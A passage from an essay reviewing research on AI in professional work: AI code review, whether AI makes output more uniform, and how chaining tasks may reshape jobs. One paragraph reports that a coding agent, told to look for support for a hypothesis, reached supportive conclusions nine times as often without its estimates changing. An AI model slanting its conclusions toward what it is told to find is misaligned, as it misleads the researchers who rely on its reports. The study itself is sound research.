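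But an inspector with a gauge already knows how wide a part should be. A programmer's change may come with only a line or two about its purpose, so the reviewer has to work out what it should do before judging whether it does it. AI reviewers can look for things that are wrong in any program, such as security holes, but they have more trouble noticing that a customer wanted something else unless somebody has written down what the customer wanted. A check can't be more reliable than the answer to Drucker's question about what the task is.

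The other big difference is that knowing the fault rate is less useful for code than for telephone parts. Suppose people re-read a sample of 400 changes that an AI reviewer has approved and find eight that are faulty. They can conclude, as Shewhart's inspectors would have, that about 2 per cent of all approved changes are faulty, give or take 1.4 points. That is nearly all a telephone company needs to know, because 200 bad parts in 10,000 require about 200 replacements. But one faulty code change may misplace a button while another charges every customer twice, and the sample doesn't show where the remaining faults are. It makes more sense to choose what people read by how much harm a mistake could do, which is close to Osmani's rule for deciding which agents may run unattended.

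Checking a sample of the work reveals more about the rest when AI did it than when a group of professionals did. Fifty lawyers have different weaknesses, but fifty copies of one model probably share theirs, so a bad clause in one contract is a good reason to search all the others for the same mistake. A factory manager who finds a worn tool checks the parts it has cut for the same reason.

Shared weaknesses were also Jeannot's concern about agents checking agents. Suppose that an author's own check misses 20 per cent of faults and a second reviewer also misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of faults get past both. If they overlook exactly the same faults, 20 per cent do, and the second review adds nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's estimate that its reviewer would have caught about a third of past bugs suggests that AI review finds some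 bugs that people missed, but misses most of them.

Programmers disagree about how AI affects code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,100 blog posts and online discussions. Some programmers think human review has become the bottleneck, and others think teams can hand review over to AI altogether. A third group worries that developers will understand less and less of their code ("comprehension debt"), because reading colleagues' changes is one way they learn what it does. Inspecting pins in a factory had no such side benefit. The researchers conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how it organises the work.

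The study's own data from open-source projects, whose code is public, show a different trend from the one at the software company. In mid-2025 these projects accepted more than half of agents' changes without human review. By early 2026 that had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same rate as for changes written by people. Maintainers have no executive telling them to double their output, and they may have learned from bad experiences, though the study can't establish why they changed.

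Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who set the agent its task counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine about 40 per cent of agents' changes, whereas 21.5 per cent of changes written by people had no independent reviewer.

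## Is the output becoming more uniform?

A law firm can standardise the method, quality or content of its employment contracts. It can make every lawyer follow the same steps, make sure that no contract goes out with an unenforceable clause, or give every client much the same contract. Any factory wants a uniform method and uniform quality. Ford wanted uniform cars too, but General Motors did well selling a variety. Most professional clients want reliable quality and content that fits their own case.

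Complaints that AI makes work more uniform are mostly about content. *Now Entering* (Horwath, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, describes Lukas Weber, a copywriter who says his executives expect him not to write at all. His AI agents pick newsletter topics, draft the text and send proposals to people who visit the company's website, and he checks the results. His competitors run similar agents built on the same few language models. Horwath, who directs AI operations at a creative technology company, expects such firms to lose whatever set them apart. That is plausible, but one copywriter's account isn't enough to tell whether rival firms' work is getting more alike.

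### The same quality

Suppose that experts score many reports out of 100 and the scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores, and about two-thirds of the reports score within one standard deviation of the average. The figures below are invented.

| | Human work | AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 5 |
| Reports below 50 | about 9% | fewer than one in a million |
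| Reports above 95 | about 5% | about one in 30,000 |
| Best of ten reports, on average | 93 | 83 |

AI helps the buyer who needs one piece of work and can't tell good from bad. A small business that wants a lease checked is much better off without the 9 per cent chance of a terrible job. Buyers who look at many pieces and keep the best one, such as publishers and investors, lose out. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) explains that a company looking for a new product can discard bad ideas without loss. Its success therefore depends on its best idea, which depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. With these scores, human work is already slightly ahead when the buyer picks the better of two.

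The buyer would need about 4,000 independent AI-assisted reports to expect one as good as the best of ten human ones. AI drafts are cheap, so the buyer could ask for more of them, but someone would have to search through them to find the best one.

The loss of top-scoring reports also depends on the AI-assisted average staying close to the human one. If the AI-assisted average rose to 90 with the same narrow spread, 16 per cent of reports would score above 95, more than three times the human share. The average may already be rising like this on some tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested more than 500 professionals on consulting, data analysis and management work. On self-contained tasks, graded from 0 to 7, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it, while the most capable models working alone averaged more than 6. People with better models did no better than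 people with weaker ones, so they probably left much of the better models' ability unused.

*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) argues that generative models inherently pull output towards the average. Experiments support part of this. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people took a word test of creativity and then wrote eight-sentence stories. Some were randomly given access to one story idea from GPT-4 or up to five, and 600 other people rated the stories without knowing who had help. Among the least creative writers, access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7 per cent and their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by 11.5 per cent, while the ratings of the most creative writers' stories barely changed.

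So the worst stories got better while the best stayed as good as before, which is a better result than in the invented example. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) measured the spread directly in 38 children, who wrote their own stories with keywords and pictures from an AI system. The variance in quality was 2.1 times as large without AI as with it, so the standard deviation was about one and a half times as large, compared with three times in the invented example.

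### The same content

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar the stories were to each other. They used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity score near 1 means two texts are very alike, and one near 0 means they have little in common. Access to AI ideas helped each writer, but it also made a story more similar to the others in its group, by about a tenth of the full range of scores among unaided stories.

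The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before Australians did, and Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used the delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions and estimated that AI wrote more than half of those published with access to the tool. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23 per cent, from 0.240 to about 0.296, and the typical petition became about 50 per cent longer.

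Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to attract a comment or reach ten signatures. One possible reason is that a polished petition stands out only while the others are rough. The site is an extreme case, though, because every draft came from the same model with the same hidden instructions.

### Do different models give the same answers?

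Companies could avoid this if their suppliers' models wrote differently from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request fifty times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's fifty answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

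These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a length and tone, which makes them look alike to an embedding program whatever ideas they contain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

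Time was compared to a river in 80 per cent of answers from 15 mostly newer models. This does not prove that the problem is specific to machines either, because people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus and nobody knows how often they would use it if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

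*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) does compare models with people. Its six models wrote mathematics problems that were 41 to 112 per cent more similar to each other than those written by people, and feedback on students' essays that was 27 to 50 per cent more similar. The models also overused the most common kinds of feedback, and they asked students to evaluate their own writing even less often than human teachers, who seldom did. This is better evidence than the metaphors, but it covers only unedited model output. A teacher who rewrites the feedback for a particular student may restore some of the variety.

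### Wording and ideas

Two contracts can use the same phrases and protect the client in different ways. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated wording from ideas by studying computer code, where the distinction is easier to measure. He analysed 61,565 programs entered in 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026.

Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps come out the same each time. Many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared to 92 per cent by May 2026. The programs also grew more alike in their variable names and in how they loaded and plotted data. But contestants continued to choose different machine-learning algorithms, and Burtch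 found no clear narrowing over time in their overall approach.

His explanation is that people tell the AI which algorithm they want and leave the rest to it, so whatever they delegate converges on the model's defaults. If he is right, uniformity will spread as people delegate more, and Weber already lets his agents suggest topics as well as write drafts. Kaggle also favours variety because its contestants are trying to beat each other. Even there, approaches were slightly less varied in contests with more AI-written code, though this effect was about half as large as the one on wording.

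Funded grant proposals that used more AI tended to be more similar to work funded the year before. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated how much AI had contributed to the summaries of proposals to the two main US science funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They compared proposals by the same researcher, so differences between people don't explain the result. They then ranked proposals by how much they differed from work the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, high rather than low AI use was associated with a ranking about five percentile places lower at NSF and four lower at NIH.

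This seems to go beyond style. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, the wording changed a lot but the distinctiveness scores hardly moved. But researchers may use AI more for their routine proposals, which would produce the same pattern without AI narrowing anyone's ideas. At NIH, high AI use went with a four-point higher chance of funding, so applicants there had some reason not to worry about submitting less distinctive proposals. At NSF, there was no detectable link between AI use and funding.

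### The same method

An AI agent left alone does not supply the one best method that Taylor wanted every worker to use. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused an exercise in which 73 teams of researchers received the same data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams chose many different methods and reached different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, twenty times each.

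Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, against 16 for a sample of the human teams, and no agent's model exactly matched any human one. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but their conclusions were less stable. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that ended in support for it rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although its estimates barely changed.

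Because using the same model doesn't guarantee the same method, a company that wants the same method every time has to build it into the software around the model, as software factories do with fixed tests and review steps.

### What scientists study

If AI narrows the questions that scientists ask, it could do much more harm than by making prose duller. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five kinds of research agent, each running on five different models, to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. Although they told the agents to be original, the average distance between ideas in the same area was 7.5 per cent smaller than between human papers. The ideas also stayed closer to the papers that the agents started from than later human research did. Four of the models were fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the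 narrowest set.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But a batch of papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less ground than a batch of the same size that did not. The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so scientists use it where data are plentiful. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly found that, in most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI.

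These comparisons don't show that science as a whole is narrowing. Papers that use telescopes cover less ground than the rest of physics, but that doesn't mean telescopes have narrowed physics. Papers using AI also made up less than 1 per cent of Hao and colleagues' collection, and most of the AI methods they used were older than language models.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes across the literature as a whole, using 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Scientists used "underscore" and "establish" more, and "good" and "happen" less. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been shrinking steadily since well before ChatGPT, as researchers crowded into deep learning. In health and life sciences it seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but most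 of the drop came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles, and removing 105 stock phrases largely eliminated it.

Published papers may lag behind changes in topic choice, since those from 2025 often report projects that began years earlier. The grant proposals were written closer to when researchers chose their topics, and they do show a shift.

### Can people put the variety back?

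Asking a model for variety helps a little. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and nobody assessed the quality of the metaphors. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) steered a model away from its usual phrases and reported 85 to 167 per cent more variety in meaning. The 16 people who tried the system rated its answers as more useful and coherent, but the trial was very small.

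Variety also depends on what people are rewarded for. In the experiment reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people writing stories with AI produced more varied ones when rewarded for originality than when rewarded for technical quality, and the technical quality was only modestly lower. This fits the Kaggle evidence, and it suggests that Weber's employer could get more distinctive newsletters by asking for them and paying for the time they take.

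In Tang and Yang's experiment, ideas from different models were further apart than ideas from the average single set, but using several models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving an AI personal information about its user makes the output less uniform. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) had AI produce 100 marketing campaigns without a person involved. All of them scored 8 out of 10 for quality, but they were very alike and averaged only 32 on the study's creativity measure. Campaigns that people made with AI scored much higher, averaging 54 with an ordinary AI and 52 with a personalised one. Personalising the AI made no difference on that measure, though the study found indirect signs that it countered sameness.

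AI can also increase variety when the alternative is sending many customers the same message. In a field experiment reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer sent customers about 2.7 million different AI-written marketing messages, while a comparison group received about 2,000 written by people. Clicks rose by 3.1 per cent. Many of the AI-written messages may have been nearly identical, but thousands of customers had been sharing the human-written ones.

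Much office work was uniform before AI, so bespoke work is not a fair baseline for judging AI's effect. Lawyers used templates, and call-centre agents read from scripts. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share of computer science papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1 to 19 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and that the trend did not change after ChatGPT's release. Some of this uniformity is useful, because readers know where to find a paper's results, and a contract clause that courts have already interpreted is safer than a new one.

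*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adds that the evidence of narrowing comes from current tools, and that more capable ones might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. That would happen only if someone wanted the variation.

### A measurement that would settle it

No existing study of real professional work both measures quality and content separately and includes a comparison group that certainly did not use AI. Such a study would need a few hundred real briefs, such as a tax question or a marketing plan, with perhaps ten professionals answering each one. Researchers would choose at random who could use AI. Specialists who didn't know which answers had AI help would score them and then group them by main recommendation.

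The scores would show the spread of quality. For content, a simple measure is the chance that two answers to the same brief, picked at random, make the same recommendation. If six out of ten consultants advise cutting prices and the other four each suggest something different, that chance is about 33 per cent. If nine advise cutting prices, it is 80 per cent. Using human judges would also show whether embedding scores can be trusted, which Schaeffer and colleagues say nobody has established at this scale.

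The group without AI would need supervision, given what happened with the metaphors. Work that firms completed before ChatGPT would be a useful second baseline.

Testing Horwath's fear requires studying whole markets. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) points out that much of the evidence comes from laboratories or early adoption, while in marketing and art the users of a tool compete with each other for attention. This competition gives them a reason to differ that people in a laboratory may not have. A company that sells AI tools could introduce a new one region by region, as Change.org did. Researchers could then track whether rival firms' work became more alike in the regions that got the tool first, and whether their clients left more readily for a cheaper firm.

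## Are jobs being split up or recombined?

Consulting firms can produce nearly identical reports by dividing the work among a researcher, an analyst and a writer, or by having one consultant do all of it with AI. Ford and Taylor made production cheaper by dividing work into separate tasks, while Brynjolfsson and Microsoft expect AI to combine tasks into broader jobs.

### Skill against hand-offs

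Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work, since a village has no use for a full-time maker of pin heads. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that in modern economies the limit is more often the cost of coordinating specialists. Specialists misunderstand each other, hold each other up, and work less hard when they share the reward with many others.

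A paediatrician who treated only one childhood disease would get very good at it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to go from one specialist to the next. Most paediatricians therefore treat nearly everything. Some specialise in diseases such as cancer and liver disease, which take so much knowledge to detect and treat that the extra skill is worth the trouble.

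Becker and Murphy write net output per worker as B(H, n) − C(n). Here n is the number of people who share the work, B is the output from specialising, which rises with general knowledge H, and C is the cost of coordination. Team size is best when one more specialist would add as much to C as to B. In their example, B grows in proportion to n^θ, where θ reflects the return on time spent learning a particular skill.

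As an invented example, suppose that B is 10n^θ and C is n. If θ is 0.5, the best team has 25 people. If coordination becomes easier and C halves to n/2, the best team has 100. If C stays at n but θ falls to 0.25, the best team has three or four.

AI could plausibly both split jobs up and recombine them. An agent that briefs the next worker makes coordination easier, which favours a finer division of labour. But years of specialised training become less valuable when an agent can supply the know-how a worker lacks, and that favours small teams of generalists.

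It is also unclear whether jobs were becoming more specialised before AI. Becker and Murphy thought that growing knowledge makes people specialise, noting that over 75 per cent of American doctors were specialists, compared with probably no more than 15 per cent in the nineteenth century. But in *The Division of Rationalized Labor* (2025), the sociologist Michelle Jackson argues that occupations have been taking on more tasks for decades. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists sixteen main tasks for people who draw wire today, including testing products, keeping stock and repairing machines.

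Both can be right, since a liver specialist covers far fewer diseases than a Victorian doctor did but probably fills in many more forms. Jackson's point matters for judging AI's effect because a job that has become broader since 2022 may have been getting broader anyway.

### One check at the end

The trade-off changes when a machine can do several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and four co-authors, treats a piece of work as a fixed sequence of steps. In the October 2026 version of the model, a person can do a step by hand or check the result after AI does it. AI can also do several neighbouring steps as a "chain", with a person checking only the last one.

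A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, fetch the data, analyse them, draft a report and present it. If AI does the three middle steps, she could check its work after each one or check only the finished report.

Suppose AI does three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and AI repeats failed work until it passes. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, success takes 1/p attempts on average. When AI succeeds at 90 per cent of steps, checking every step takes about 33 minutes in total (3 × 10/0.9). All three steps succeed 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so checking only at the end takes about 14 minutes (10/0.73). The data scientist could also check twice, once after two steps and once after the remaining one.

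| AI's success rate per step | Check every step | Check twice | Check once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 minutes | 23 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 43 | 35 | 29 |
| 60% | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| 55% | 55 | 51 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 40% | 75 | 88 | 156 |

If she can only check everything or check once, she should switch to checking once at a success rate of about 58 per cent. If she can also check twice, she should go from three checks to two at 50 per cent, and from two to one at about 62 per cent.

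Her total time changes smoothly, but the way she works changes abruptly. Between 61 and 63 per cent, she stops seeing an intermediate result. Further improvements in AI also become more valuable after the switch. One extra percentage point of reliability saves her about 1.1 minutes just below it and about 2.1 just above. Demirer and his co-authors think this helps to explain why steam, electricity and computers brought modest gains until firms reorganised around them.

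The model assumes that checking a finished product takes no longer than checking its last step, but this assumption isn't crucial. At 90 per cent reliability, checking every step would be worthwhile only if a single final check took more than 24 minutes.

A more worrying assumption is that the person notices every failure. A wrong figure that AI introduced when fetching the data may look reasonable in a finished report. Suppose that a checker who looks at every step misses a fifth of faults, but one who sees only the final product misses half. At 90 per cent reliability, checking only the final product would raise the share of accepted reports with a fault from about 6 to about 16 per cent. The chain saves 20 minutes of checking, and whether that justifies the extra faults depends on what the report is for.

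### When AI gets a step that people do better

Economists usually assume that each task goes to whoever does it relatively well. When tasks form a chain, who does a step also depends on the steps before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* illustrates this with a three-step example.

| Step | By hand | Each check of AI's attempt | AI's success rate | Average checking time if checked alone |
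|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the person only has to check the final result, which takes four minutes. The chain works only about one time in four, so the person makes that check 3.9 times on average, for a total of 15.6 minutes.

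AI therefore does the second step, even though it is bad at it and a person could do it in about half the time. Chaining only the second and third steps would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately, so the second step isn't worth automating on its own. It goes to AI because it lies between a time-consuming step that AI does reliably and a result that is quick to check.

The order of the steps can also determine whether a firm uses AI at all. In another of the paper's examples, a process has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. When they alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. When the two steps that suit AI are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes. Forecasts based on how many of a job's tasks AI can do would give both processes the same score.

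### Why jobs could get broader or narrower

So far the model has kept each person's job fixed. Over a longer period, an employer can also regroup tasks into different jobs, and must again choose between paying for skills that workers use only part of the time and paying for the time spent handing work on. A job's cost is still its total skill multiplied by its total time, including hand-offs.

The position of hand-offs matters as well as their number. A half-finished analysis is harder to pass on than a signed-off specification, because the person handing it over has to explain everything behind it. In the paper's example, three tasks need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. A hand-off takes three hours after the first task but half an hour after the second. The first column of figures below comes from that example, and the other two show what happens under two hypothetical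 versions of AI.

| Who does what | Cost before AI | AI cuts the first task's skill level from 3 to 1 | AI cuts the time for every task to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, one task each | 18.5 | **10.5** | 10.4 |
| One does the first two tasks, another the third | **18** | 11 | 3.6 |
| One does the first task, another the last two | 24 | 16 | 10.5 |
| One person does everything | 30 | 20 | **3.0** |

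Before AI, the employer gives the first two tasks to one person to avoid paying an expensive worker for a three-hour hand-off. If AI reduces the skill needed for the first task, the worker who does it becomes cheaper and the hand-off costs less, so the cheapest plan is three narrow jobs. If AI makes every task much quicker without changing the skills involved, the employer pays for few hours of unused skill in a broad job, so it is cheapest for one person to do everything.

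Quicker hand-offs, which neither change involves, would again favour narrow jobs. Demirer and his co-authors therefore don't predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower. They say it depends on how much skill, time and coordination AI removes.

### Three tests of the chaining model

The researchers tested their model on records of the tasks that people bring to Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do those tasks, so the researchers had an AI model arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which members of the American Productivity & Quality Center had listed 13,482 steps in the order people carry them out.

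If chaining matters, the steps that AI does should come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in O*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue, both longer than the runs that appeared when the researchers shuffled the steps 1,000 times. These runs are still short, since a run of one is a single task with no AI-assisted neighbour, and most AI use in these data doesn't look like a chain.

The next test compared similar tasks in different occupations. After allowing for differences between kinds of occupation or kinds of task, the researchers found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. That is a sizeable difference, because people use AI for only about 13 per cent of O*NET tasks. AI use in tasks two places away made no clear difference.

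The last test examined whether people use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered through the work. In the business catalogue, people did use it less, even among processes with the same share of suitable steps. In the O*NET occupations, the researchers found no detectable effect. They think the results differ because the catalogue records a real order of work, while the O*NET order is an AI model's guess. That is plausible, but the catalogue contains no information about AI use, so the researchers had to give each step the label of the most similar O*NET task.

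The researchers emphasise that all three results are correlations. The records show that people use Claude for two neighbouring tasks, but not that anyone handed over both at once and checked only the second. The tests leave out job boundaries because the researchers thought too little time had passed for firms to redraw them.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

Workers may start doing other people's tasks before anyone rewrites their job descriptions. Chin and Richmond (2026) looked for signs of this in more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight fields, including law, sales, design and engineering. Their report, *Work at the Frontier*, was published by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An AI model matched each message to a work activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's occupation.

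Of the messages about occupation-specific work, 43.5 per cent concerned an occupation other than the sender's. The share was 77 per cent for customer service staff and 75 per cent for designers. Salespeople, for instance, asked for help with financial calculations, and designers with marketing materials.

These figures exclude the 61.5 per cent of messages that concerned generic work such as writing emails. Of all the work messages, 16.8 per cent concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own.

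Even that share probably overstates how much jobs have changed, because people ask for help with what they find difficult. A lawyer who drafts contracts unaided and uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would appear in the data as someone who works only on spreadsheets. Chin and Richmond also didn't see whether anyone used the answers or whether a specialist checked them, and they can't tell what the same people would have done without AI.

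Among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9 per cent of messages crossed occupational lines in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts, compared with 16.3 per cent in those with more than a hundred. This fits Becker and Murphy's theory, since someone in a tiny firm often has no specialist to hand a task to. The difference is small, though, and there was no consistent pattern among the heaviest users.

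### What clients ask freelancers for

Freelance marketplaces give a better view of how people combine tasks, because clients write down what they want done and what they will pay. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) studies job postings on the marketplace Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI makes freelance projects bigger and more valuable. The study is descriptive and doesn't claim to measure what AI caused.

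They sorted the work into more than 400 standard tasks and compared AI-related postings with the rest. A posting counted as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving something AI had made. These postings averaged slightly more tasks, 3.35 compared with 3.19. They were more likely to ask for three or four tasks, but no more likely to ask for five or more.

AI-related postings also combined tasks in more unusual ways. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. On average, 8.4 per cent of the pairs in AI-related postings were uncommon, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings.

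The higher share of uncommon task pairs in AI-related postings is weaker evidence of recombination than it seems, because much of the gap with ordinary postings comes from the AI tasks themselves. According to the study's appendix, the uncommon pairs mostly joined an AI task to a traditional one, such as generating video with AI and then editing it. Between 12 and 16 per cent of these mixed pairs were uncommon. When both tasks were traditional, only 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of the pairs in AI-related postings were uncommon, depending on how the researchers defined an AI task. That is close to the rate in ordinary postings, although the two calculations weight the postings differently. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine.

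Fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. If fixed-price projects follow the same pattern, most of the extra budget pays for more work and very little for higher rates.

Larger projects could mean that one freelancer is doing what several people used to do, but they could equally mean that clients have become more ambitious or that AI projects are new and fiddly. The researchers didn't follow the same clients over time, which would help to separate these explanations.

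Clients may be doing some of the recombining themselves, which Upwork's data would not capture. A client who drafts a blog post with ChatGPT avoids handing the work to a freelancer. Content writing makes up 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations in the study's sample but only about 1.3 per cent of Upwork postings. Postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall in the two years from early 2023. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fitted this pattern, either losing share on Upwork when they were relatively common on ChatGPT or gaining share when they were relatively rare there.

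### What employers put in job adverts

Most professionals are employees, so adverts for ordinary jobs matter more than freelance projects. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses a sample of 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. AI models listed the tasks in each advert and judged whether generative AI could at least halve the time each one takes. The paper defines a job's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that could be sped up this much.

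Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Employers can lower it by hiring for different jobs or by changing the tasks in the same jobs. For example, if half of all adverts are for analysts, whose exposure is 60 per cent, and half are for site managers, whose exposure is 20 per cent, the average is 40 per cent. If the analysts' share of adverts then falls to 40 per cent and the site managers' exposure falls to 10 per cent, the average falls to 30 per cent. The change in hiring accounts for four points of that fall and the change in tasks for five. The last point arises because the job whose tasks changed also makes up a larger share of adverts.

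Wang and colleagues found that changes in hiring accounted for 52 per cent of the fall in exposure since the third quarter of 2023, and changes in tasks for 39.5 per cent. The combination of the two accounted for the rest. Studies that give each occupation a permanent exposure score would miss the changes in tasks.

AI isn't the only possible cause. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that adverts for occupations highly exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released, around the time American interest rates rose sharply. Higher rates could explain much of the change in hiring. They less obviously explain why employers rewrote the tasks within the same kind of job, although firms may also describe jobs differently when money is tight.

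These results show that the content of jobs is changing, but not whether jobs are getting broader. An employer that deletes "draft monthly reports" from an advert may have narrowed the job, as Garicano expects of weak bundles, or may have replaced that task with two others. The study's method is also poorly suited to counting tasks, because the AI model listed between three and ten for every advert, however long the real list was.

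In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 British civil service vacancies and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. About 65 per cent of the variation in those estimates was between tasks in the same role, while profession and grade together explained only 4 per cent. The researchers classify 56 per cent of posts as having low exposure and little variation between tasks, so AI could take over little of the work in them. About 37 per cent combine more exposed tasks with less exposed ones, which gives managers something to split up or rearrange.

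Recruitment fell in jobs more exposed to AI. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a job one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 10 per cent fewer adverts. Adverts seemed to fall slightly less for jobs that mixed exposed and unexposed tasks, which would fit with managers keeping such jobs and changing their content. But that effect was too weak to distinguish from chance in any single year.

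To see how managers might rearrange the work, Ledingham and colleagues had an AI model redesign 80 teams, removing one post from each. The number of posts fell by 6.4 per cent, from 1,256 to 1,176, as instructed. The number of distinct roles fell by much more, from 603 to 496, because the model merged roles in 66 of the teams. Removing a post required moving work to other roles in only some of those teams, so the model seems to have merged roles even where it did not have to.

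No manager made these changes, and the simulation leaves out one side of Becker and Murphy's trade-off by assuming that anyone can pick up a colleague's work without losing expertise. Merging two roles therefore has no downside in the model, so it is unsurprising that the result was broader jobs. Ledingham and colleagues also suspect that some of the overlap between roles in the simulation came from departments reusing the same advert template.

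In a separate exercise, the AI model redesigned 10,000 individual roles one at a time, replacing about 12 per cent of the tasks. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI's output, and checking and similar work rose from 8.7 to 14.5 per cent of the working week. This is also only a simulation, but it fits the chaining model, in which people's only remaining part in an automated stretch of work is to check it at the end.

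### Counting the hand-offs

Company records could answer the question better than adverts or chat messages. Many firms keep event logs, in which software records each step in a case, when it happened and who did it. Demirer and his co-authors used eight such logs, including one of loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, to check how well their AI model could put tasks in order. Such logs could also show how many people work on each case and how often it passes from one person to another.

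Suppose that a loan application takes twelve steps and that four people share them equally. AI could change this in several ways.

| | People per case | Hand-offs | Steps each person does | Steps each person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Work split more finely | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
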